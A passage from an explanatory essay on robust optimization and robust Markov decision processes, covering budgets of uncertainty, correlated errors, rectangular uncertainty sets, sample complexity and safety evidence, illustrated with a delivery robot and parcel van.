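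There are too many ways to choose 24 parcels out of 100 for a computer to check each one. But finding the worst choice is itself a linear program, and Bertsimas and colleagues explain how to use duality to replace that search with a few extra variables and constraints. The robust problem is then an ordinary linear program, only somewhat larger.

The plan is certain to work if no more than Γ coefficients change. If more of them do, it will probably still work. Bertsimas and Sim prove that when the errors are independent and symmetric around zero,

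probability of breaking the constraint ≤ exp(−Γ² / 2n)

The proof for the van starts from the fact that the load exceeds the limit only if the errors add up to more than Γ kilograms. For one error e and any positive number θ, the average of exp(θe) is at most exp(θ²/2). Because the n errors are independent, we can multiply these averages, so the average of exp(θ × total error) is at most exp(nθ²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the total error exceeds Γ is at most exp(nθ²/2 − θΓ). Setting θ to Γ/n minimizes this expression and gives the bound exp(−Γ²/(2n)).

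For 100 parcels and a 1 percent risk, the bound requires 30 kg of spare capacity. Bertsimas and Sim also give a sharper bound, which lowers this to about 24 kg. We can check that figure by assuming that each parcel is exactly 1 kg too heavy or too light, with equal probability. The total error exceeds 24 kg only if at least 63 parcels are too heavy, which happens 0.6 percent of the time. With 23 kg spare, the risk would be just over 1 percent.

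Γ grows only with the square root of n, so longer lists need a smaller share of full protection. A shipment of 10,000 parcels would need about 230 kg, or 2.3 percent of full protection. Six parcels would need full protection, because all six are heavy 1.6 percent of the time.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had earlier obtained a similar guarantee using ellipsoids. According to Bertsimas and colleagues, an ellipsoid of radius Ω limits the risk to exp(−Ω²/2). For the van, this approach again gives 30 kg. The problem is then no longer a linear program, but computers can still solve it efficiently.

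Bertsimas and Sim tested their method on a knapsack problem, in which the planner picks the most valuable selection from 200 items of uncertain weight without exceeding a weight limit. Full protection lowered the value of the selection by 5.5 percent. Protection against about 37 items (Γ ≈ 37) lowered it by only 1.54 percent, and their sharper bound put the risk of breaking the limit at no more than 0.57 percent. Eliminating that remaining risk would add a loss more than twice as large as the first 1.54 percent. This is still consistent with the loss growing fastest at first, because each of the first 37 units of Γ lowered the value by more, on average, than each of the remaining 163.

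Their second experiment was a portfolio of 150 stocks, in which stocks with higher expected returns were also riskier. With no protection, the planner puts all the money into the stock with the highest expected return, 1.200 for each unit invested. As Γ rises to about 17, the planner spreads the money over more and more stocks, and the expected return falls gradually to 1.168. It stays there until Γ reaches about 40, when the planner puts everything into the least risky stock and the expected return drops at once to 1.150. The certified return doesn't drop suddenly, because both portfolios guarantee the same amount at that value of Γ.

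The third test, on PILOT4, had a less favourable result. PILOT4 is a linear program that researchers use to test optimization software, and protecting it against uncertainty in its coefficients worsened the objective by about 7 percent. Each constraint has only a few uncertain coefficients, so, as with the six parcels, errors have little chance to cancel out.

### Errors with a common cause

The discount also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the depot weighs all 100 parcels on one scale, which is equally likely to read 1 kg too low or 1 kg too high. If it reads too low, every parcel is 1 kg heavier than listed. A driver who leaves 24 kg spare will break the weight limit half the time, and that risk stays the same until she leaves the full 100 kg.

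If ten scales each weigh ten parcels, there are ten independent errors of 10 kg. Keeping the risk below 1 percent takes 80 kg of spare capacity, which is much closer to the figure for one scale than for a hundred. The driver therefore needs to count the independent causes of error rather than the parcels.

Checking that errors are uncorrelated is not enough, because uncorrelated errors may still occasionally all go the same way, and the driver would need a great many mornings of data to rule that out. Bertsimas and colleagues give a guarantee that uses only the means and covariances of the uncertain numbers, without assuming independence. If the protection is Δ standard deviations, the risk is at most 1/(1 + Δ²). To guarantee a risk of at most 1 percent, Δ has to be 9.95. A hundred uncorrelated 1 kg errors have a total standard deviation of 10 kg, so meeting this guarantee takes 99.5 kg of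 spare capacity, almost as much as full protection.

Widening the set of probability distributions does not solve the problem if the estimate at its centre assumes independence. That estimate gives the event "all 100 parcels are heavy" a probability of about one in 10³⁰, so the event is nearly as absent from the model as the landslide was. A Kullback-Leibler set of radius 0.01 allows the event a probability of at most about one in 6,000, whereas the true probability with one faulty scale is one in two.

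A learned world model, such as a neural network that predicts how slippery each stretch of road will be, probably makes some independent errors. If a separate test drive supplied the data for each stretch, the random noise in those measurements should mostly cancel out over a long route. But the same network makes all the predictions, usually from the same sensors and data, so even with millions of parameters it may have only a few independent causes of error. If nobody collected data in winter, the network may underestimate the danger on every stretch at once, as in the case of the single scale.

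Planning makes matters worse. In Bertsimas and Sim's analysis, the true values vary symmetrically around the listed ones. With a learned model, the estimates vary around the truth, and the planner sees them before choosing. The planner is then more likely to choose a plan whose errors make it look better than it is, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The errors in the chosen plan therefore tend to point the same way, even if they were symmetric before the choice.

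The large reductions in the price of robustness seen in the knapsack problem therefore seem unlikely to apply to AI systems, unless the designer can show that the model's errors have many separate causes. If the errors have a single cause, the relevant figure from that experiment is the 5.5 percent loss under full protection, and on a long task the same error can cause further loss at every step.

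## Why does model uncertainty cost more over long tasks?

Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point a day for as long as it keeps running. Its operator believes that it never breaks down, but each day it has a 1 percent chance of breaking down for good. Her forecast for tomorrow is only 1 percent too high. Over the first ten days, though, the robot earns 9.6 points on average instead of the 10 she expects, about 4 percent less, and over the first hundred it earns 63 instead of 100. The model is equally wrong every day, but the gap grows because a breakdown also loses the points from every later day.

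### Planning one step at a time

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available, the reward for each action in each state, and the transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action. The transition probabilities are the part of the world model that the planner is unsure about.

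A reward received later usually counts for less. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the planner gives to a reward one step away. At γ = 0.99, a point tomorrow counts as 0.99 points today and a point in a hundred days counts as 0.37. A point at every step forever is worth

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

which is 100 points. We can therefore think of 1/(1 − γ) as the effective length of the task.

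To find the best policy, a planner could try them all, but with two actions and fifty states there are already about 10¹⁵ ways to assign an action to each state. Richard Bellman's shortcut, from the 1950s, works with v(s), the most that any policy can earn on average starting from state s:

v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ × average of v(next state) ]

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the average uses the transition probabilities for s and a. The unknown v appears on both sides, so a computer starts with a guess, such as zero everywhere, calculates the right-hand side, and uses the result as its next guess. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on the true values. Longer tasks have γ closer to 1 and take more rounds. Cutting the error to a tenth can take about 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 230 at γ = 0.99.

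The 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui put a second optimization inside this equation:

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over plausible probabilities of the average of v(next state) ]

For each action, the planner assumes the plausible transition probabilities that lead to the worst future on average, then picks the action that does best under those assumptions. Grand-Clément shows that repeated guessing still converges, and at the same rate. The solution gives the highest certified value from every starting state, and the actions that attain the maximum make up the worst-case policy. Both statements require the plausible set to meet a condition, which holds for the robot's job because it has only one uncertain state.

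### Two factors of length

How much can the loss grow? Take any one policy, and let v be its value in the best-estimate model and v′ its value in another plausible model. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state and action, and that the two models' transition probabilities are never more than δ apart in total variation. The first reward is the same in both models, so the difference comes entirely from what follows:

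v(s) − v′(s) = γ × [ average of v in the best-estimate model − average of v′ in the other model ]

We can split this by adding and subtracting the average of v in the other model. One part is then the change in the average of v when only the next step's probabilities change. A total variation error of δ can change an average by at most δ times the range of the quantity. Since v lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), this part is at most γδ/(1 − γ). The other part is γ times the average difference between v and v′ one step later. If D is the largest difference in any state, then

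D ≤ γδ/(1 − γ) + γD

and therefore

D ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)²

The same limit applies to the best-estimate price. The best-estimate policy's certified value is within this limit of its promised value, and the worst-case policy's certified value is at least as high. The gap between promise and guarantee is therefore within the limit, and the best-estimate price is never larger than that gap.

The upper limit on the loss grows with task length for two reasons. A longer task has more steps at which the model can be wrong and more future reward to lose at each one. At γ = 0.99, an error of δ = 0.001 per step gives a limit of 9.9 of the 100 points. At γ = 0.999, where the task is effectively ten times as long, the same error gives a limit of 999 of 1,000. That figure is too high because it counts some future rewards as lost more than once, but the loss can still reach about 500 points. Keeping the loss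 to a tenth of the total on the longer task requires a model ten times as accurate, which usually takes far more than ten times the data.

Mistakes about rewards cause much smaller losses than mistakes about transition probabilities. If the planner knows the transition probabilities but overestimates every reward by δ, the loss is δ/(1 − γ), or 0.1 points for δ = 0.001 at γ = 0.99.

### A job that can end

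In the robot's permanent job, let ε be the highest plausible chance that it breaks down on a given day. The robust Bellman equation for a running robot is

v = 1 + γ(1 − ε)v, so v = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ε))

For comparison, suppose the robot loses only the next day's point when it breaks down, and is then as likely to run as before. The table shows the certified value of both jobs at γ = 0.99.

| Highest plausible chance of a breakdown per day | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 1.5% | 5% |
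|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified value if a breakdown ends the job | 100 | 91 | 50 | 40 | 17 |
| Certified value if a breakdown costs one day | 100 | 99.9 | 99 | 98.5 | 95 |

With a model error of 0.1 percent, the job that can end loses 9.0 points, close to the general bound of 9.9, so the bound can't be much improved for small errors. With an error of 5 percent, the bound is 495 points, which is useless for a job worth 100.

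The job with one-day breakdowns loses so little because its future hardly depends on what happens today. A running robot and a stopped one differ in value by one point. Substituting that difference for 1/(1 − γ) in the derivation removes one of the two factors of task length and reduces the bound to 99δ, which is exactly what this job loses. Uncertainty therefore causes such large losses on a long task because the robot could end up in a much worse state with no way back. The same arithmetic applies to harm, since a 0.1 percent chance of an accident per day becomes a 63 percent chance of at least one over a thousand days.

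Backups can change the shape of the curve as well as its size. For a single decision, the certified value falls fastest at small radii. But suppose the robot crashes only if its brakes fail and then its emergency brakes also fail, each with probability at most ε. The worst-case chance of a crash is ε², which is 1 percent when ε is 10 percent and 4 percent when ε is 20 percent. The loss grows slowly at first and then faster as ε increases, because a crash requires both failures.

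A warehouse now offers to lease the robot for a fee worth 40 points in total, whatever happens to the robot. The worst-case policy keeps the robot on the street as long as 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) is above 40, which holds until ε reaches about 1.5 percent. Just past that point, the operator leases the robot out, and the best-estimate price jumps from 0 to 60 points.

At the jump, giving up 60 points barely improves the worst case, since the robot would have earned nearly 40 points on the street even in the worst model. If ε is 5 percent, leasing raises the worst case by 23 points. Since leasing loses 60 points if there are no breakdowns and gains 23 if the breakdown rate is 5 percent, it does better on average only if the 5 percent rate is more than 72 percent likely (60/83), assuming these are the only two possibilities. An operator who widened her estimate of the daily risk from 1.4 to 1.6 percent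 to be safe would give up 60 percent of the job's value if the best estimate was right.

### A worst case for every state

The robust Bellman equation lets Nature pick the worst probabilities separately for every state and action. This gives the right answer only if the plausible set contains every combination of these choices. Researchers call such a set rectangular, or more exactly (s,a)-rectangular, because in a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes, the choice of x doesn't restrict y, unlike in a circle.

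Many real uncertainties are not like this. Suppose the robot has to take one parcel over a paved hill on Monday and another across a muddy field on Tuesday. The hill is passable only without frost, and the field only with frost, because frost hardens the mud. The operator knows that the chance of a frost-free morning, p, is the same on both days, but knows only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected number of parcels that arrive is

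p + (1 − p) = 1

This total doesn't depend on p, so model uncertainty should not lower the certified value. But a rectangular set allows p, the chance of a frost-free morning, to differ between the two days. In the worst case, p is 0.3 on Monday and 0.7 on Tuesday, which gives each parcel a 30 percent chance of arriving and lowers the certified value to 0.6.

If a courier offers a service worth 0.8 parcels, the rectangular planner accepts and loses 0.2 parcels in every model the operator considers possible. Leasing out the robot gave some protection against breakdowns, but hiring the courier protects only against a week in which the chance of frost changes between Monday and Tuesday, which the operator has ruled out.

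If she had not ruled it out, 0.6 would be correct. Grand-Clément makes this precise by letting Nature choose new transition probabilities at every step, after seeing the current state and the planner's action. For any policy that depends only on the current state, the worst case is then the same as if Nature chose one fixed model from the smallest rectangular set containing the original set. Planning with a rectangular set therefore amounts to planning against a world that can change at every step in response to the planner's actions.

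Letting Nature switch models during a task also removes the benefit of learning. In Grand-Clément's coin-toss example, where a single attempt reveals which action works, his formulas give a certified value at γ = 0.99 of about 49 with memory and 25 without it. If Nature could switch models before each attempt, memory would be useless and the certified value would fall back to 25.

Rectangular sets don't lower the certified value when the same model is worst in every state. If frost closed both the hill and the field, the worst case would be p = 0.3 on both days, and the certified value would be 0.6 with or without rectangularity. The artificial loss appears only when the same unknown makes some states worse and others better.

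This loss can also compound over long tasks. Suppose a robot must cross 50 hills and 50 fields, with a 1 percent chance of being lost on each. Frost can raise the risk to 2 percent on every hill and remove it on every field, and a thaw can do the reverse. In either case, the robot has at least a 36 percent chance of finishing, compared with 37 percent under the best estimate. A rectangular set allows a 2 percent risk on all 100 stretches at once, so the guaranteed chance of finishing falls to 13 percent.

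*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for assuming rectangularity. Planners often estimate the probabilities for each state and action from separate samples, so the uncertainty is separate for each state and action. The assumption also keeps the robust Bellman equation valid.

The statistical reason for using a rectangular set is weaker than it looks, and much weaker than the computational one. Separate samples give independent errors, so the errors rarely all point in the harmful direction. A rectangular set still protects against the case where they all do, as full protection did for the van's parcels.

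### Why planners keep the assumption

When the uncertainty set is rectangular, a computer can often find the worst-case transition probabilities very quickly. For example, if each probability may differ from its estimate by at most a fixed amount, the computer sorts the possible next states by value, then moves probability from the best to the worst until it reaches the limits. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues use this step in policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates and improves a policy. They prove that, for a fixed discount factor, the method finds the exact solution in a number of arithmetic operations bounded by a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions alone.

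*On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to sets that limit the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. But the choice of distance matters even among rectangular sets. The paper shows that if the set uses ordinary straight-line distance, deciding whether the worst-case value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots does. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for that problem, which has been open since 1976. For most purposes, an approximate value is enough and remains easy to compute.

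Without rectangularity, a planner can't rely on the Bellman equation to give the right answer. The equation takes its minimum in each state separately, which effectively replaces any set of models with a rectangular one. Grand-Clément proves that if the equation gives the right answer for a closed set under every reward, starting point and discount factor, then the set must be rectangular, at least across states and once we include all mixtures of its models. A planner who applies the equation to a coupled set, in which the probabilities in different states depend on each other, still gets a valid guarantee, but it may be far too low.

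Finding the true worst case can then be extremely hard, even for a robot that has no choices to make. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors, which can be illustrated with a robot that moves between ten places connected by one-way roads. It starts at a depot and earns a point whenever it is there. The probabilities of moving from one place to another are uncertain, but they are linked by a rule that, for each place, the probabilities of arriving from all the places the robot could come from must add up to 1. The worst case keeps the robot away from the depot for as long as possible. If the roads allow it, this would be a tour that visits every other place exactly once before returning. Finding out whether a road network contains such a tour is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard, and no fast general method for solving it is known.

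The same example shows how much the coupling can raise the certified value. Under Nature's rule, the robot earns at least 10.5 points at γ = 0.99, whether or not a tour exists. If we drop the rule to make the set rectangular, and two of the other places are connected by roads in both directions, Nature can send the robot back and forth between them forever. The certified value then falls to 1, the point the robot gets for starting at the depot.

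Choosing a policy is no easier. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that the best policy for a coupled set may need to remember the whole history, and that finding it is computationally hard in general. According to Grand-Clément, finding the policy with the best worst case is NP-hard even with only two plausible models. Planners can therefore either describe their uncertainty accurately, in which case they may be unable to compute the answer, or make it rectangular and give up performance to guard against worlds they know are impossible.

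### Ways to keep some of the coupling

One way out is to move the uncertainty from the transitions to the rewards, when the problem allows it. If a parcel fails to arrive on Monday, the robot can still set out on Tuesday, so we can treat p and 1 − p as uncertain rewards for the two days. Grand-Clément shows that this makes the problem much easier. To get a policy's value, we multiply the discounted time it spends on each action in each state by the reward there, then add up the results. When the transition probabilities are known, those times are fixed for each policy, so the value is linear in the rewards. A linear program can then find the best policy even if the rewards are coupled, as long as linear constraints describe the set of possible rewards. For the two parcels, the linear program certifies the full value of 1. This doesn't work for the journey over hills and fields, where a failure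 prevents everything that follows.

A second approach keeps the coupling between actions within a state. Wiesemann and colleagues called such sets s-rectangular. Suppose the robot must cross a river by one of two drawbridges, and an operator raises one of them for boats each morning. The east bridge is free with probability p and the west bridge with probability 1 − p, where p is again between 0.3 and 0.7. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, each bridge could be free only 30 percent of the time, so the certified chance of crossing is 30 percent. In an s-rectangular set, the same p must apply to both bridges and can't depend on which one the robot takes. A robot that tosses a coin to pick a bridge then gets across half the time, whatever p is.

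The Bellman equation still works for s-rectangular sets, as long as they contain all mixtures of their members. However, the best policy for such a set may have to choose actions at random. Grand-Clément bounds how much randomness it needs. If a single unknown number determines the probabilities in a state, choosing between two actions is always enough. He also points out that random choices can be hard to justify to practitioners, for instance in medicine. S-rectangular sets also don't help with the hill and the field, where the coupling is between different states.

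Factor-based sets do link different states. Suppose every street is a known mixture of asphalt, cobbles and gravel. The operator is unsure how each surface affects the robot, but the effect is the same in every street. The transition probabilities for each state and action are a weighted average of a few unknown distributions, called factors. The weights are known, and each factor varies independently of the others. Grand-Clément calls these sets r-rectangular, where r is the number of factors.

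Grand-Clément proves that sharing a few factors doesn't make the worst case milder if the rewards depend only on the current state and action. A broken robot is then worth the same whichever street it broke down in, so the worst behaviour for gravel in one street is also the worst in all the others. The certified value is therefore exactly what it would be if each street's probabilities could vary separately within the same ranges. Sharing may still help the operator, because she can combine the data from every gravel street and use a smaller radius.

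Sharing matters if the reward also depends on the next state, because the same outcome can then be good after one action and bad after another, as frost is for the hill and the field. But finding the worst case for a single policy then becomes NP-hard again, even with one factor. For factor-based sets, the problem is easy when the reward doesn't depend on the next state, but in that case sharing doesn't reduce pessimism.

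*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (Mannor, Mebel and Xu, 2012) proposes a different kind of restriction, a limit on how often the world may depart from the best estimate. It works like the budget of uncertainty for the van's parcels, except that it counts steps rather than coefficients. To plan with it, we add a counter of the remaining departures to each state, then solve the ordinary robust Bellman equation on the larger set of states.

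For the robot's permanent job, suppose that the daily chance of a breakdown is zero, except on at most k days, when it can be as high as 5 percent. In the worst case, those days come at the start, when there is most to lose. The job is certified at 95 points with one such day, 78 with five and 62 with ten, compared with 17 when there is no limit. The operator leases the robot to the warehouse only if she has to allow for 21 or more such days. This is a large improvement, but it depends on the errors being occasional, and an unnoticed motor fault would raise the risk every day.

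Mannor, Mebel and Xu later generalized the counter in *Robust MDPs with k-Rectangular Uncertainty* (2016). In a k-rectangular set, Nature's past choices can restrict its next one, but the models still open to it always form one of at most k sets. A label attached to the state records which set applies. The label needs only one value for an ordinary rectangular set and eleven for a budget of ten departures. If the chance of a frost-free morning can only be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, a label with three values can carry Monday's choice over to Tuesday, and the certified value for the two parcels is again 1.

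Both methods are simplest when the planner can see the counter or the label, because the policy they produce may depend on it. That is reasonable for a visible event such as a breakdown or a storm. It is much less reasonable for a set of whole world models, such as a dry, a wet and an icy town, which is the kind that Cohen and Hutter and Bengio and colleagues build from a posterior. The label would then name the true model, which the planner doesn't know. If the label has to stay hidden, the operator again faces the problem that is NP-hard for two models, and will probably have to accept an approximate solution or allow the town to be icy on one street and dry on the next.

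## How far do more data and later corrections lower the price?

An operator can lower the price of robustness by collecting data to shrink the set of plausible world models, or by putting off part of the decision until she knows more. Either can bring the price close to zero, but only if she can observe what she is unsure about soon enough to act on it.

### From observations to a radius

Suppose that crossing a street has S possible outcomes, such as arriving on time, arriving late or losing the parcel, and that the robot has crossed it n times. The observed frequencies form the centre of the plausible set. The operator now needs a radius large enough for the set to contain the true probabilities. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the usual choice. With probability at least 1 − δ,

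sum of the absolute errors in the S probabilities ≤ √( (2/n) × ln(K × 2^S / δ) )

for all K combinations of state and action at once.

The bound comes from checking all 2^S events, where an event is any group of outcomes, such as "late or lost". By Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability of one event differs from its observed frequency by more than t in a given direction with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Adding this up over all events and all K combinations gives K × 2^S × exp(−2nt²). Setting that equal to δ and solving for t bounds the largest error in any event, which is the total variation distance. The sum of the absolute errors is twice as large.

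For one street with five outcomes and 95 percent confidence, 100 crossings give a radius of 0.36, or 0.18 in total variation. In the worst case, 18 percentage points of probability therefore move from the best outcome to the worst. After 10,000 crossings, only 1.8 points can move. The radius shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. Switching to the Kullback-Leibler divergence doesn't improve this rate, because its radius shrinks as 1/n but the loss grows with the square root of the radius.

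This rate is a problem for long tasks. For a task with an effective length of 100 steps, an error of 0.001 per step can reduce the total value by about a tenth. The formula requires 3.2 million street crossings to reach that accuracy. In a town with 50 locations and two actions at each, it requires 21 million samples of every action, because it allows for the robot ending up at any location.

### Fitting the set to the decision

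Much of that data rules out errors that don't affect the plan. Suppose five outcomes are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points, and each occurred 20 times in 100 crossings. The average is 3 points, but under the worst model in the set above it falls to 2.28.

But the operator only needs a lower limit on the average, not on each of the five probabilities. If her prior treats all combinations of probabilities as equally likely, her posterior after the same hundred observations gives a 95 percent probability that the average is above about 2.77. The deduction then falls from 0.72 points to 0.23.

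Petrik and Russell built a planning method on this idea. Planning over several steps makes choosing the set of models circular, because the set has to fit the values of the next states, those values depend on the policy, and the policy depends on the set. Their algorithm starts with a guess at the values, builds the smallest set that gives a safe estimate for that guess, and plans with it. It then adds the resulting values to the list that the set has to cover, and repeats until the set already covers the new values. The final set only has to contain some model that is at least as bad for the chosen policy as the true model, which may lie outside the set.

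Petrik and Russell compared these fitted sets with Hoeffding sets and with ordinary Bayesian sets, which are the smallest sets around the posterior average that hold enough of the posterior. The fitted sets gave the tightest guarantees in every test. A guarantee with 95 percent confidence should fail about 5 percent of the time, so one that never fails is too cautious. In a one-step problem, the guarantees from the Hoeffding and ordinary Bayesian sets never failed, while those from the fitted sets failed at almost exactly the permitted rate.

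In two longer problems even the fitted sets never failed, so they were still too cautious, probably because they allow a separate worst case for every state and action. The benefit also depends on the prior. Ordinary Bayesian sets barely improved on Hoeffding sets when the prior contained little information, and Petrik and Russell note that one can construct examples with an arbitrarily large or small benefit.

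The tests assigned zero probability to any transition missing from the data, to keep the Hoeffding sets from becoming too wide. Like the Kullback-Leibler sets that left out the landslide, these sets can't support a guarantee against accidents that nobody has seen.

### What a clean record proves

If each trip has a probability p of causing harm, the chance of n independent trips without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

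(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean crossings, the limit is about 1 percent. The approximation is poor for small n, but we can solve the equation exactly. The five clean crossings the operator saw on the hill give a limit of 45 percent, so they rule out very little without a prior.

When no accidents occur in n days, the upper limit on the plausible accident rate shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so ruling out frequent accidents takes much less data. In the example of the robot that can break down for good, about 200 days without a breakdown bring that limit below 1.5 percent. The worst-case policy then stops leasing the robot to the warehouse, and the best-estimate price falls from 60 points to zero.

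Showing that robots meet a limit of one accident per million trips takes three million trips without an accident. A company with 100 robots that each make ten trips a day would need just over eight years to complete them. One accident would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trips. The robots would also have to be far safer than the limit to pass reliably. If their true risk were exactly one in a million, they would have a 5 percent chance of completing three million trips without an accident, and even at one in ten million the chance would be only 74 percent.

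The trips must also be typical of later ones. Three million trips in one dry summer give no evidence about safety on ice. The count must also start again after a software update that changes the policy, unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect the risk.

A world model can reduce the number of trials by breaking an accident into parts. For the robot that crashes only if its brakes and emergency brakes both fail, it is enough to show that each set fails at most once in a thousand trips, provided the failures are independent. This takes about 3,700 tests of each set without a failure. If a frozen cable can disable both sets, the chance of an accident could be as high as one in a thousand. Testing directly for joint failures would take about as many trips as the original test, so the saving depends on how strong the engineers' other reasons are for believing that the brakes fail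 independently.

### Do robust policies need more data?

In the examples so far, data made the plausible set smaller. Much of the research on robust reinforcement learning instead fixes the set's radius in advance. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) consider a planner that draws samples from a simulator and allows for differences of up to a radius σ between the simulator and the real world. They ask how many samples the planner needs to find a policy whose certified value is within ε of the highest possible. More samples locate the centre of the set more accurately but leave σ unchanged.

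The table gives their results for S states and A actions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared relative change in the probabilities.

| Planning problem | Total number of samples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Robust, total variation | SA / ((1 − γ)² × max(1 − γ, σ) × ε²) |
| Robust, chi-squared | at most SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |

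By these formulas, robust planning with total variation never needs more samples than ordinary planning, and at γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1 it needs a tenth as many. With a chi-squared radius of about 1, it needs 100 times as many, and Shi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. At most other chi-squared radii, the number of samples they prove sufficient is still larger than the number they prove necessary.

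The total variation result follows from how little the states differ in value once Nature can interfere. From any state, Nature can send a share σ of the probability to the worst state. Let M and m be the highest and lowest certified values of any state. The best state earns at most 1 point now, so

M ≤ 1 + γ × [(1 − σ)M + σm]

Subtracting m from both sides and rearranging gives

M − m ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − σ))

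For γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the values of the states differ by at most about 9 points, compared with up to 100 in the ordinary problem. Errors in the transition probabilities matter less when these values are closer together, so the planner can use rougher estimates. It plans for something to go badly wrong within about ten steps, so precise knowledge of what would happen later is of little use.

The planner searches for the best policy in a more pessimistic problem, and σ stays at 0.1 however many samples it draws. Needing fewer samples therefore does not mean losing less reward to robustness.

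Chi-squared sets need more data because they magnify errors in the probabilities of rare events. If the simulator gives an accident a probability q, the highest plausible probability is

- q + σ with total variation
- q + √(σ × q × (1 − q)) with chi-squared

If q is one in 10,000, a chi-squared radius of 1 makes the highest plausible chance of an accident about 1 percent, a hundred times q. But if the planner's samples include no accidents, the planner estimates q as zero, and the highest plausible chance is also zero. Missing this one rare event lowers the worst case by about one percentage point per step, compared with a hundredth of a point under total variation.

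Kullback-Leibler sets have the same weakness. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of samples needed can grow in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest transition. If that probability is one in a million, the paper's lower bound at γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.25 is about 600 times the number of samples ordinary planning needs, again ignoring constants and logarithms. At very small radii, robust and ordinary planning need about the same amount of data.

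If the rarest transition has probability p, a radius as large as ln(1/p) lets Nature make any possible outcome certain, so the planner only needs to know which outcomes are possible. Wang and colleagues find that this takes about SA/p samples, whatever the desired accuracy. The planner has to draw enough samples to see a rare event at least once, as with the rule of three.

A later result also qualifies the good news about total variation. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* studies tasks scored by their average reward per step. Let H₀ and H_σ measure how much the total reward depends on the starting state, in the ordinary and the robust problem. Ordinary planning needs about SA × H₀/ε² samples. For a small enough ε, robust planning needs about

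SA × [min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²] / ε²

If H₀ and H_σ are both 100 and σ is 0.1, this is eleven times the ordinary requirement. H_σ can be this large because the paper lets the radius differ between actions. If the radius were the same for every action, H_σ would be at most 1/σ, which is 10 here, by the argument about M and m. Unequal radii are also more realistic when the set comes from data, since the operator knows more about actions the robot has tried often.

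A planner that works from old records, with no simulator, can learn only from what the robot happened to do. Shi and colleagues find that the number of records it needs depends on the share that come from the least-tried combination of state and action. If 100 combinations appear equally often, each makes up 1 percent of the records. If the rarest makes up only 0.01 percent, the planner needs 100 times as many records in total by their formula.

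### When more data do not help

If the records contain no examples of an action, the formula gives no guarantee, and a cautious policy can prevent any examples from being recorded. Suppose the operator doesn't know whether the hill is dry or icy, so the robot always takes the detour. Both models give the same probabilities for everything that happens on the detour, so Bayes' rule never changes their relative probability. If the hill is dry, the company loses 1.9 points on every trip. Evidence about the hill has to come from another source, such as a thermometer or another company's robots.

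Data from the wrong source can do harm. An operator who simulates ten million crossings learns the simulator's slip rate very precisely. If she builds a confidence set from those crossings alone, it will be tiny and will probably exclude the real street. The calculated price of robustness falls almost to zero, but the guarantee no longer applies to the street. Keeping σ fixed, as Shi and colleagues do, avoids this mistake, but someone then has to choose σ from knowledge of how simulators and streets differ. Real data can cause the same problem if every model under consideration leaves out something important, such as the weight of the parcel.

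Unrecorded harm weakens the rule of three. If the robot's log captures a tenth of the accidents it causes, three million trips with no recorded accident limit the chance of a recorded accident to one in a million per trip, but the limit for any accident is ten times higher, at one in 100,000. If nobody knows what share of accidents the log captures, a clean log gives no limit. This seems to be a serious problem for harms that appear late or far away, because a longer record of the same kind doesn't reveal them.

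Data also go out of date. Suppose the robot crosses a street once a day and the slip rate can drift by up to 0.1 percentage points a day. If the operator uses the last n days, her margin of error at 95 percent confidence is roughly

1.22/√n + 0.001 × n/2

The margin has two parts. The first covers chance and comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The second covers drift, since the average observation in n days of records is n/2 days old. Their total is smallest at about 114 days, when it is 17 percentage points, and adding older records increases it. Recording a hundred crossings a day instead of one would cut the margin to 3.7 points, whereas without drift the same increase in data would cut it to a tenth of its size. A sudden change, such as an oil spill, can make even the previous day's data useless.

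### Decisions that can wait

The operator may not need to settle every question in advance. Suppose the hill is either dry or icy, and she has to choose one route for the whole winter. The worst-case policy takes the detour, which earns 8 points either way but gives up 1.9 points if the hill is dry. If the robot has a reliable thermometer and can choose each morning, it takes the hill when it is dry and the detour when it is icy. The certified value is still 8 points, but the best-estimate price falls to zero.

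Adjustable robust optimization builds this into the planning problem. Let x stand for the decisions the planner has to make now, y for those that can wait, and u for the uncertain facts. If the planner fixes everything in advance, the lowest guaranteed cost is

min over x and y of [ max over u of cost(x, y, u) ]

If y can wait until u is known, it is

min over x of [ max over u of ( min over y of cost(x, y, u) ) ]

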